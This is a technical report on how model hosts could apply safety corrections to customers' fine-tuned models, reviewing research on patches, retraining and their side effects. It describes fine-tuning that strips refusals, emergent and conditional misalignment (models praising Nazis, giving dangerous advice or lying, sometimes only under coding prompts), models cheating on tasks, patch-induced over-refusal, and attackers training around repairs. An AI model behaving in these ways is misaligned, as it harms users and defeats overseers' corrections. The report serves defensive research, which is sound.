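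Fixed weights matter most to customers who have tested a product thoroughly. The Microsoft blog post *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025) announced an extra 12 months of support for fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because not every customer had time to retrain and re-evaluate before the base models retired. It also quotes Discovery Bank's head of actuarial and data science, who says fine-tuning let the bank replace several steps with one and use a smaller model. He thought it highly likely that the bank could not have launched its AI product at scale without fine-tuning and Microsoft's support.

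If a host changed that model without telling the bank, the bank's test results would be for a model it was no longer using. A correction meant to stop dangerous answers might also make the model refuse ordinary questions about debt, or change the layout of a reply that other software had to read. If a client later disputed an answer, the bank might be unable to reproduce it. The change would be especially awkward for a bank that had to show a regulator how it tested the model.

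OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts strengthen this argument. Both make the customer responsible for judging whether a model's output is suitable for its purpose, and a customer can hardly do that properly if the model may change without notice.

Fixed weights don't guarantee stable behaviour, however. A host can update a filter while keeping its promise not to change the weights, and a request that used to work may fail. A customer will usually notice a block, and Microsoft's filters can label the content with the category that triggered them. A change to the weights could alter replies without any such sign.

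### The case for compulsory corrections

A correction that customers have to request will miss the fine-tunes that need it most. Customers who trained a model to be harmful won't request it, and many satisfied customers will never get round to it. The people at risk are often the customer's users or strangers, who never agreed to be less safe so that the customer's model could stay stable.

Hosts already impose other changes. Microsoft warns that the weights of its preview models may change, and when it retires a preview model, it either moves customers to a replacement or shuts the model off. Customers get at least 30 days' notice but cannot stay on the old version. Customers using generally available models can decline automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model with less notice if it finds security or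 compliance problems. Fine-tunes have a separate retirement schedule, and Microsoft doesn't make clear how an emergency retirement would affect them.

OpenAI's contract seems to allow it to correct the weights. The company may update its services and has to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. A customer who receives such a notice has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice to do so. OpenAI might therefore not have to notify a customer of a safety correction if the model still performed the customer's task as well as before. If the correction made the model worse at that task, OpenAI would have to notify the customer but would not need consent. OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so any promise in the documentation that a snapshot will not change would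 limit its ability to make these corrections.

The case for forcing a correction on customers is much stronger than the case for keeping it secret from them. Announcing a correction can reveal to attackers what the old model still does wrong, but a host can often add a filter first and explain the weakness later. The host can then offer a corrected copy alongside the old fine-tune and set a date for switching the old one off. Customers would have time to test the copy, and those who ignored the announcement would still get the correction. Thirty days may be enough for a small company but is probably too short for a bank.

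Filters do little against a problem like flattery, so the old model would keep giving bad answers during the notice period. The host would have to weigh that harm against the damage an untested change might do. For mild flattery, a few months' notice seems reasonable. If a fine-tune were encouraging people to stop taking essential medicine, the host should shut it down or replace it at once, regardless of any promises about stability.

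### Whether hosts have changed customers' weights

The hosts' terms and guides describe filtering, suspension and retirement in some detail, but they do not describe safety corrections to the weights of a customer's existing fine-tune. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, mention fine-tuning only in connection with customers' rights to the files they upload. They neither reserve nor waive a right to alter the resulting model.

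The same terms are much more explicit about GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise with their own instructions and files. A user who shares a GPT gives OpenAI a licence to modify it, and OpenAI may remove any GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. The terms have no equivalent clause for fine-tunes.

Microsoft's and Amazon's lifecycle rules both cover when customers can train, deploy and keep using a fine-tune, but not whether the host may edit one that is already running.

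A host may still have changed a customer's weights at some point. Customers never see the weights, so a host could replace them and keep the fine-tune's name. To check for changes, a customer could send the same test questions every week and compare the answers. But a language model's answers often vary between runs, so the customer would need many questions to detect a small change, and even then might not be able to tell whether the host had changed the weights or the filters.

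## Adding a safety patch to an existing fine-tune

A host could correct the weights of its fine-tunes by giving each one more safety training, but a large host may hold thousands. To reduce this work, researchers have looked for a safety patch that the host prepares once for a base model and then adds to every fine-tune of that base. In the simplest versions, the host needs neither the customer's data nor the customer's help.

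### The arithmetic of a patch

Adding a patch makes the deployed model a sum of three parts:

deployed weights = base + customer's change + λ × patch

The customer's change is the weight difference, and the number λ sets the strength of the patch.

Researchers made the early patches by training a copy of the base model on harmful answers until it stopped refusing, then subtracting that copy's weights from the base's weights. The difference points from unsafe behaviour towards safe behaviour. RESTA (2024) adds this difference to the fine-tune, and EnchTable (2025) works similarly. Li and colleagues explain that both rely on task arithmetic, the idea that adding together two changes made to the same base model should give a model with both abilities.

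At a given strength, the patch changes a weight by the same amount whatever the customer's training did to it, so a strength high enough to correct a malicious fine-tune can distort an honest one. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.40 in the spoiled copy, so the patch is +0.10. An honest customer's training has moved the weight to 0.58, and a malicious customer's training has moved it to 0.20. At a strength of 1, the malicious customer's weight rises only to 0.30, still far from the base. A strength of 3 brings it back to 0.50 but also raises the honest customer's weight from 0.58 to 0.88, a value that nobody's training would have produced.

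Projection methods, such as SafeLoRA (2024) and SafeDelta (2025), trim the customer's change to the weights rather than only adding to it. They compare the change with a reference direction that separates safe models from unsafe ones, and shrink the part that seems to affect safety. If the skill the customer trained lies in the same part of the change as the damage to safety, trimming removes both.

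Li and colleagues applied RESTA at the same, gradually increasing strength to two fine-tunes, one from a malicious customer and one from an honest customer who wanted summaries of conversations. The share of harmful requests that the malicious customer's model handled safely rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. Over the same range, the honest customer's score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell from 50.4% to 6.3%, so the honest customer's product would have been useless well before the malicious customer's model was safe.

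A host could choose a different patch strength for each customer, but it would have to work out how damaged each model was and then test several settings. This extra work would cancel much of the saving that made a patch attractive.

### TRACE: training the patch while the model gets worse

Li and colleagues designed TRACE for a fine-tuning service where the customer chooses the training data, the number of passes over it and the learning rate. The host prepares the patch without seeing any customer's data.

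To make the patch, TRACE alternates between two steps:

1. It switches the patch off and trains the whole model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones. The model becomes slightly less safe and slightly better at the ordinary tasks, as a customer's fine-tune might.
2. It freezes the model, switches the patch on and trains only the patch. The training examples are harmful requests paired with a refusal, and ordinary tasks paired with good answers.

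The next round starts from the model the first step just made worse. By the end, the patch has been trained to restore refusals at many stages of damage without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. The patch is a rank-64 LoRA adapter, much smaller than the full weight changes it is meant to counteract.

Li and colleagues made one patch for each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each patch, they used 5,000 harmful examples from the public dataset BeaverTails and 5,000 ordinary instructions from another, WizardLM. They then simulated customers fine-tuning the models on different data. Malicious customers trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. Honest customers trained on summaries, database queries or school maths problems, and a mixed group combined one of these tasks with 500 harmful examples.

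TRACE raised the safety rate (the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe) of the malicious customers' models from between 2% and 18% to 100% for all six combinations of model and dataset. In the mixed group, the safety rate with TRACE was at least 94%, and the customers' task scores changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. On the two fine-tunes used to test RESTA's strength, TRACE reached a safety rate of 99.7% and left the summary score at 50.4%.

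The table gives the results for one customer, who trained Llama on a mix of maths problems and harmful examples. The last column is the extra computing time for each fine-tune, excluding the time to load and save the model. OneShot, a 2026 method, briefly trains the finished fine-tune on a single safety example.

| Method | Safe answers | Maths score | Seconds per fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12% | 40% | – |
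| RESTA | 21% | 43% | 6.7 |
| EnchTable | 22% | 43% | 430 |
| OneShot | 33% | 40% | 15 |
| SafeLoRA | 92% | 33% | 123 |
| SafeDelta | 98% | 2% | 27 |
| TRACE | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |

SafeDelta made this model safe but destroyed its ability to do maths. On Qwen, however, the same method raised the mixed customer's maths score from 59% to 78%. Its effect is erratic, so a host could not promise customers that improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had damaged some of Qwen's original maths ability and that trimming the change restored part of it.

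TRACE's advantage comes mostly from the patch, not from how it is added. When Li and colleagues put the TRACE patch into RESTA's formula, RESTA reached 97.8% safety with a summary score of 46.3%. Varying how damaged the model was while training the patch also mattered. A patch trained only on the undamaged base gave 16% safety, and one trained only on the most damaged version gave 9%, no better than having no patch. When they left the ordinary tasks out of the second step, the patched model kept repeating the same words, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68% to 25%, about the level of guessing.

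Preparing the Llama patch took about 21 minutes. Adding it to a fine-tune then took 0.41 seconds, so a host could patch 10,000 fine-tunes in a little over an hour of computing. The same job would take about 42 hours with OneShot and about 50 days with EnchTable, though a host could spread either over many machines.

The near-perfect safety scores depend on the judge, so they are less certain than they look. For the malicious customers who trained on 500 examples, the main judges rated at most 10% of the unrepaired models' answers safe. A second judge, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Luna, found that a model trained on that dataset refused 58% of requests before the patch and 96% after it. Both kinds of judge found a large improvement, but they disagreed about how much the fine-tuning had damaged safety.

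Li and colleagues also measured safety only on fine-tunes with harmful examples in their training data. For honest customers' fine-tunes, they checked that the patch preserved task performance, but not how unsafe the model had become or whether the patch made it safer. Most of a host's customers are presumably honest, so evidence about the safety of their fine-tunes has to come from elsewhere.

### How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

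Three groups of researchers have measured how safety changes when customers train on mostly ordinary data. Behrouzi and colleagues sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to each of ten fine-tunes that other people had published for uses such as medical consultation, finance, programming and Korean. The average attack success rate was 44.5% for the base models and 53.8% for the fine-tunes.

Individual models varied widely around the average. A version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini trained for reasoning in Chinese rose from 25.7% to 58.0%, while a Russian version of a small Llama model became safer, falling from 40.5% to 32.1%.

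In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) did the fine-tuning themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner. They trained five open models on each of four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. None of the tasks involved harmful requests, but average attack success still rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. After training to label the sentiment of short texts, Qwen3-1.7B answered 61.5% of the harmful requests in one test set, up from 34.0%.

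*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) scored public fine-tunes, including some deliberately made unsafe, on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general knowledge. The average safety score fell by 4.9 points for the Llama models with about a billion weights. It hardly changed for the small Qwen models, but their over-refusal worsened by 20.1 points, so a patch that only adds refusals would be the wrong treatment for them.

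So an honest customer's fine-tune is usually somewhat less safe than its base, though much less damaged than the malicious fine-tunes Li and colleagues used to test TRACE. A host can't assume that every fine-tune has lost safety, or that all have lost the same amount. The percentages can't be compared across these studies, because a jailbreak is much harder to refuse than a plain request for something dangerous.

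### Repairs tested on ordinary fine-tunes

Behrouzi and colleagues' own method, NeST, produced the largest improvement on fine-tunes of this kind. The researchers first run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and record the activity of its neurons, the individual units inside each layer. A simple classifier then picks out the neurons whose activity best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. NeST groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and applies the same weight change to every neuron in a group.

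With NeST, the host can reuse the list of neurons and groups for every fine-tune of that base, but it has to train the weight changes separately on each one. This training adjusts only about 400,000 numbers on average, in models with billions of weights. The safety data pairs plain harmful requests with refusals and ordinary questions with helpful answers, and contains no jailbreaks.

Across the ten fine-tunes, NeST reduced average attack success from 53.8% to 0.8%, and none remained above 1.6%. The medical consultation model's rate fell from 64.7% to 0.4%. The rates after NeST are much lower than those of the original bases.

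Behrouzi and colleagues do not report whether the medical model was still good at medical consultation. They measured general ability only when they applied NeST to the base models, where scores fell by about 1 point on maths, 5 on science questions and 4 on general knowledge. Before patching customers' models, a host would want to know how much worse they would perform on the customers' own tasks.

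Wang and colleagues did measure this and found smaller safety gains. They make a SafeGene patch by training an adapter on a deliberately weakened copy of a safe model until the copy behaves like the original. They keep the parts of the adapter in the layers that react most strongly to harmful prompts. For each fine-tune, they adjust only the patch's strength, one number per layer, using a small set of safety examples suited to that fine-tune.

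SafeGene lowered average attack success from 39.9% to 28.4%, slightly below the base models' 32.2%. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks was 90.06% before the patch and 90.12% after. Attack success fell by 21.5 points on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by only 4.4 on Llama-3-8B.

Most of the reduction in attack success seems to come from the part that a host can prepare in advance. When Wang and colleagues left every layer's strength at 1 on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success was only 1 to 1.6 points higher than when they adjusted the strengths. A host with thousands of fine-tunes might reasonably skip the adjustment.

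The results here also depend on the judge. The main judge counted about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as successful before the patch and 32% after it. A different model judged a sample of 2,400 answers and counted only 80 successful attacks before the patch and 11 after. Both judges again found an improvement, but a host couldn't use either judge's numbers alone to decide whether a fine-tune was safe enough.

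SafeLoRA also performed better in Wang and colleagues' comparison than in Li and colleagues'. On the ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, it cut attack success by about 7 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The older methods may make honest customers' models modestly safer and fail mainly when a customer has trained on harmful data.

### Strengthening the refusal signal

Other patches need no training. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. In many models the result is a refusal direction, which makes the model refuse when added to the activations and comply when removed from them.

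Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use this to build a patch called SPECTRA. They take the refusal direction r from the base model and write it into selected weight matrices of the fine-tune. If a matrix would normally produce the output h, the patched matrix produces

h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

The researchers choose the strength α. The filter Π keeps only the part of the output that resembles what the matrix produces for harmful prompts, and rᵀΠh measures how far that part already points towards refusal. A harmful request should therefore get a large push towards refusal, and a request for a recipe almost none.

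Chhabra and colleagues tried SPECTRA on five published fine-tunes for medicine, law and finance, built on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On harmful finance questions, attack success fell from 71.8% to 7.0% for the finance version of Gemma, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for the finance version of Llama. Results against automated jailbreaks were also mixed. With TAP, which searches for a working jailbreak by sending the model many prompts, attack success fell from 58% to 0% on the Llama law model but rose from 8% to 10% on the Gemma finance model.

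The researchers also chose the settings separately for each fine-tune. A host would have to do the same or find settings that worked for all of them.

A safety patch may not restore the refusals a model lost in fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on up to 100 harmful examples and then tried several repairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, writing the original refusal direction back into the activations recovered little of the lost refusal. Copying in the original model's complete activations at the right layer restored it, so in that model the damage involved more than one direction.

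Lee and colleagues changed activations instead of weights and started from models trained to be harmful, so their result does not contradict SPECTRA. Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal in their medical Llama model was only about a quarter weaker than in the base model. If the rest of the model still works, strengthening the signal may be enough. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers may have lost more than the signal, so a host that can't tell which kind of model it has shouldn't rely on this repair alone.

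Lee and colleagues also tested trimming the customer's change by removing the two strongest patterns from each matrix of weight differences. On four models that had been trained only briefly, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes over the harmful data but only 35% after eight. Customers of fine-tuning services can often choose the number of passes, so a host would meet this problem even if no one tried to defeat the repair. TRACE did much better on the equivalent test. Its safety rate stayed at or above 98.7% as Li and colleagues increased the number of passes from 5 to 30.

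Trimming may also undo much of what the customer gained from fine-tuning. In models fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples, Lee and colleagues removed just enough patterns to restore refusal. On average, the models kept 28% of their gain on a score that compares their wording with reference answers, but 98% of their gain in the probability they assigned to those answers. The first number matters more to customers who care about the exact form of the output, as many people who pay for fine-tuning do.

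### Over-refusal after a patch

A patch that made a model refuse everything would get a perfect safety score. Some of the researchers checked for this, but their prompts varied widely in difficulty.

| Repair | Harmless prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA, five fine-tunes | 1,000 everyday instructions | 0.2 points more refusals on average |
| NeST, base models only | 500 reasoning questions | 0.9% refused after the repair |
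| Removing the two strongest patterns | Safe questions that resemble dangerous ones | 0.8% refused, against 3.5% for the original models |
| Safety Direction Adapter, Llama 1B | Three over-refusal test sets | 2.1 points more refusals |
| Safety Direction Adapter, Llama 8B | Same three sets | 4.4 points more refusals |
| Safety Direction Adapter, Qwen 27B | Same three sets | 7.6 points more refusals |
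| RESTA, Llama 1B | Same three sets | 1.6 points fewer refusals |

The SPECTRA and NeST results are reassuring about over-refusal only on easy prompts. Few models would refuse an everyday instruction or a reasoning question, even after a badly made patch. Over-refusal is more likely when a nurse asks about a fatal dose or a programmer asks how to kill a process. SPECTRA still compares well with other repairs on the easy prompts. When Chhabra and colleagues applied another repair, SafeMERGE, to the same fine-tunes, refusals rose by 15 points.

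Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter resembles SPECTRA, but it has no filter for harmful activity and uses the same strength for every fine-tune of a given base. On the small Llama models it raised the safety score by 8.5 points, compared with 5.9 for RESTA. RESTA did enough better on over-refusal that the two methods tied when Han and Takahashi averaged all four scores.

Part of the over-refusal came from the harmless prompts that Han and Takahashi used to calculate the safety direction. When they replaced specialised test questions with everyday instructions, a 4.8-point increase in a Russian fine-tune's refusals of harmless requests became a 1.2-point decrease. The change also fixed over-refusal in a Qwen fine-tune, but reduced its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

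Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test of over-refusal, which is a serious gap in the case for TRACE. TRACE trains the patch to answer every harmful request with one fixed sentence, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." A patch trained that way could easily refuse acceptable requests too. The unchanged scores on maths and summaries show that it doesn't refuse plainly harmless work, but they don't show whether it would refuse the nurse's question. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave ambiguous requests to later work.

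### Restoring old refusals and adding new ones

A patch that restores the base model's refusals does not add new ones. A host would need a new refusal if, for example, the developer decided that its models should stop explaining a laboratory technique they used to explain.

Nearly all of the evidence is about restoring refusals that a model used to make. The researchers test kinds of harmful requests that developers have wanted models to refuse for years. For example, SPECTRA shows that a patch can strengthen refusals that an honest customer's training has weakened, and TRACE shows that a patch can bring refusals back after a malicious customer has removed nearly all of them.

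Some patches made fine-tunes safer than their original base models. Average attack success was 0.8% with NeST, compared with 44.5% for the base models, and 28.4% with SafeGene, compared with 32.2%. The small Llama models with the Safety Direction Adapter scored 59.3 for safety, compared with 55.8 for the base. These results make it more plausible that a patch could get fine-tunes to follow a new safety standard, but none of the researchers tested this by changing the standard.

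The methods probably differ in how well they could do this. SPECTRA strengthens a refusal the model is already inclined to make. If the old base model treats the laboratory technique as ordinary chemistry, the filter will detect little harm in the request and the patch will have little effect. TRACE and NeST learn from examples of what to refuse, so a host could add questions about the technique to the training data, which seems likely to work for a clearly defined topic. A direct test would be to choose a subject the base model discusses freely, train a patch to refuse it, and check that the fine-tunes refuse that subject but still answer questions about closely related ones.

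A revised standard may also require something other than a refusal. A developer might want its models to answer more medical questions, or to respond to someone in distress with support instead of a stock apology. Reversing the sign of a refusal patch would make the model more likely to answer medical questions, but also dangerous ones. Correcting flattery would need a patch for a different behaviour. Behrouzi and colleagues suggest that their method could find and adjust the neurons behind other behaviours, but they have tried it only on safety.

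### From open test models to a host's own

All of these experiments use open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, because researchers need the weights. The closed models that customers fine-tune may be much larger, and their developers have trained them for safety in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. Li and colleagues say they do not know whether a patch of the same size would work on a much bigger model. Han and Takahashi's results suggest that side effects could grow with model size. Over-refusal rose most on their largest model, although that model also came from a different family than the smaller Llamas.

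Each base model needs its own patch. A host offering fine-tunes of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano would need at least three, and would have to replace them whenever the standard changed. The host could afford this if the computing cost grows roughly in line with model size, but checking the results may cost more. The Safety Direction Adapter improved the average score of the small Llama fine-tunes but made three of them slightly worse overall, so a host would have to test every patched model.

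Lee and colleagues built a detector to tell from the weights alone whether their trimming method had repaired a model, but it caught only 3 of 14 failures. The host therefore has to test each model with prompts. It can test refusals itself, but it may have to rely on the customer to test the model on the customer's task. The refusal tests would still miss misbehaviour that survives the repair and appears only in response to unusual prompts.

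Deliberate attempts to get around a patch are another gap. Li and colleagues leave them to future work, arguing that it would cost a customer too much to submit job after job until the patch failed on one. Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew about their trimming repair could train a model that the repair did not fix at all. But their attacker controlled the training process, while a customer of a hosted service usually controls only the data and a few settings.

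The danger is also smaller for existing fine-tunes, because customers finished training them before the patch existed and so could not have trained against it. Customers could still look for new jailbreaks after the host applied the patch, or train the model further if the service allowed that. The host could add the patch again at the end of each new training job, but by then customers would expect it.

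## Running safety training again and testing whether it worked

A host can train a fine-tuned model further on examples of the behaviour the developer now wants. This takes more work per model than adding a ready-made patch, but the host can choose examples that suit the model and teach it more than refusals. Testing whether it worked is the hard part, because a repaired model can respond safely to the usual test questions and still misbehave on prompts that resemble the customer's training data.

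### How a repair run works

The host runs an ordinary training job on safety data, starting from the customer's fine-tuned model rather than the base model. As with a patch, the customer's change stays in the weights, so the new training has to counteract the harmful part of that change without damaging the useful part.

Safety retraining can use supervised training or preference training. Preference training, which uses pairs of good and bad replies, suits a fault like flattery. If a man wants to put his retirement savings into a friend's restaurant, for example, the good reply might ask about the restaurant's debts, and the bad one might call the plan brave.

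A common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] )

p(good) is the model's current probability of producing the good reply, and p₀(good) is the fine-tune's probability before the repair. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms inside the bracket are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. Because the formula measures every change from the customer's own fine-tune, it somewhat encourages keeping the customer's style.

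The host also has to choose how many safety examples to use and whether to mix in some of the customer's training examples. Too few safety examples may leave the bad behaviour in place, while too many may weaken the skill the customer paid for. Including the customer's examples helps the model keep that skill, but if some of them caused the bad behaviour, retraining on them would reinforce it.

### A few hundred good examples can be enough

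Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

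Researchers at OpenAI then reversed the effect with very little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous reply. That is 140 examples, though the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

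The test used 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. A second model marked answers as misaligned if they showed malicious intent towards people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Repairing the model with correct health advice worked nearly as well as using secure code and left 0.5% of answers misaligned, so the repair data did not have to come from the subject that caused the damage. But the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice.

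On a wider set of tests, every bad behaviour became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller repair for restoring lost refusals. They used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to write database queries, after which the model answered 12.4% of harmful requests. Ten refusal examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts in a training file, cut this to zero. The model's score on database queries fell only from 100 to 99.8.

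That is weak evidence that the repair preserves the skill a customer trained into the model, because GPT-4.1 already scored 97.5 on the queries before any fine-tuning. The older Llama-2-7B is a better test because fine-tuning raised its score from 14.9 to 99.4. A repair with one refusal example then cut attack success from 15.4% to zero and left the score at 99.4.

How well the single safety example works depends on which one is used. In a Llama-2 model trained on harmful answers, a general refusal to help someone bypass security checks reduced the attack success rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more safety examples hardly improved safety and made the models noticeably worse at the customer's task.

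This is the OneShot method that did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison of patches. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. Li and colleagues used 500 harmful examples. Zhang, He and colleagues used 100, but they also report full recovery after 500 and 1,000 in other tests. The choice of safety example, the training settings or the judge might explain the different results. A host should try the method on its own models before relying on it.

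Retraining also worked less consistently on OpenAI's smaller models. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them on correct answers to the same questions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the full-size model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to its original level, but the average for all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. When they trained the models on 6,000 insecure programming answers and then 6,000 secure ones, the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, ended slightly worse, at 0.23 instead of 0.21.

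These scores look worse than OpenAI's partly because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, 40% of sets of ten will contain at least one harmful answer. A score of 0.43 therefore doesn't mean that 43% of the answers were harmful. But for a host worried about rare failures, the worst of ten answers may be a more useful measure.

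### Misbehaviour that survives 10,000 good examples

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of repeated safety training on a hosted model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave them research access without its usual safety filters, which might have blocked the same training data from an ordinary customer.

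They first fine-tuned each model on insecure code, then trained it further, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of a helpful, harmless assistant answering requests. The requests came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. They repeated the whole process with three random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the training examples, so different seeds give slightly different models.

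To test the results, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 100 answers to each. Then they asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless and only makes the conversation look more like programming. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with this instruction.

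The more good examples the models received, the less often they misbehaved. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It also did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But with the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data.

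With 100 answers to each of eight questions for each of three seeds, there were 2,400 answers in total. The 0.41% rate with the coding instruction is therefore about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without it. Because these counts are so small, the tenfold difference is very rough. Even if every answer were independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from less than two to several hundred.

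The pattern is much better established than the ratio. It also appeared in GPT-4.1, and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 good examples. It appeared again when the good examples came from a different dataset, Alpaca. Other programming cues had the same effect, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

The repair still helped a lot. In a related experiment, GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the coding instruction. If the unrepaired models started near that rate, the repair with 10,000 examples removed more than 98% of the misbehaviour. A host that rejected the repair because it was incomplete would leave users with a much worse model.

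But a host that asked only the plain questions would have approved the model and missed its bad behaviour in the conversations that matter most to this customer. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code will mostly send it code, which is the condition that brings out the bad behaviour.

The rate in normal use is probably below 0.41%, because the eight questions are unusually likely to provoke bad answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these questions after seeing the results. The original misaligned GPT-4o gave bad answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

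The gap between tests and use may be larger for agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who took models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and gave them further safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the models as agents. A host therefore can't rely on a chat test to show that a fine-tuned model is safe to make payments or edit files.

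Few honest customers would train a model on thousands of sabotaged answers, and many models wouldn't become broadly misaligned from such training. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this misalignment in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models they tried. Milder faults could still go unnoticed in the same way. A repaired fine-tuned model might stop flattering people in general conversation but still flatter them when a request arrives in the customer's usual format.

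### What to put in the repair data

Safety examples seem to work much better when the model is trained on them after the bad examples than when the two are mixed together. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model behaved well on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction. In the repair experiment, insecure code made up a larger share of all the training, yet the rate of misaligned answers ended at 0.41%.

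A host should remove bad examples from the customer's data before mixing it into repeat safety training, or it will lose some of the benefit of training on good examples last. Checking the examples one at a time may not be enough. According to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on answers that are acceptable in their original context can still cause unsafe answers elsewhere. For example, a frank answer about fatal doses might be right for a hospital pharmacist but wrong for an anonymous member of the public.

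Adding clean examples can also make a model more misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with a system prompt that set passing the grading script as the model's only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When clean answers under a normal assistant prompt made up four-fifths of the training set, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%.

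Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples lead the model to associate the bad behaviour with the unusual prompt rather than with the task. If every training example contains both, the bad behaviour could go with either. Clean examples of the same task without that prompt rule out the task. Unrelated clean data alone did not produce the effect.

Suppose a customer's fine-tuned model flatters people, and every request in its training data begins with the company's standard header. If the host retrains the model on candid replies to similar requests without the header, it may learn to be candid only when the header is missing. The host should also include candid replies to requests with the header.

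This advice is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues used small models and mixed the good and bad data in one run. A good test would be to repeat the 10,000-example repair of GPT-4o with half of the conversations inside coding templates and see whether the remaining 0.41% disappears.

### Which training method to use

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six training methods for making models unsafe and for repairing them. Four were supervised methods, including LoRA, and two were preference methods, DPO and ORPO, the second of which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training. The researchers made the models unsafe with 390 harmful questions and answers, and repaired Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 950 preference pairs. They then asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions and assessed the answers by majority vote of three judges.

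DPO generally repaired Llama best, but the model became worse at general tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. DPO was no longer the best method when the damage came from fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA, a compressed version of LoRA. This exception matters because Microsoft uses LoRA for its customers' fine-tunes, and other hosts probably do too.

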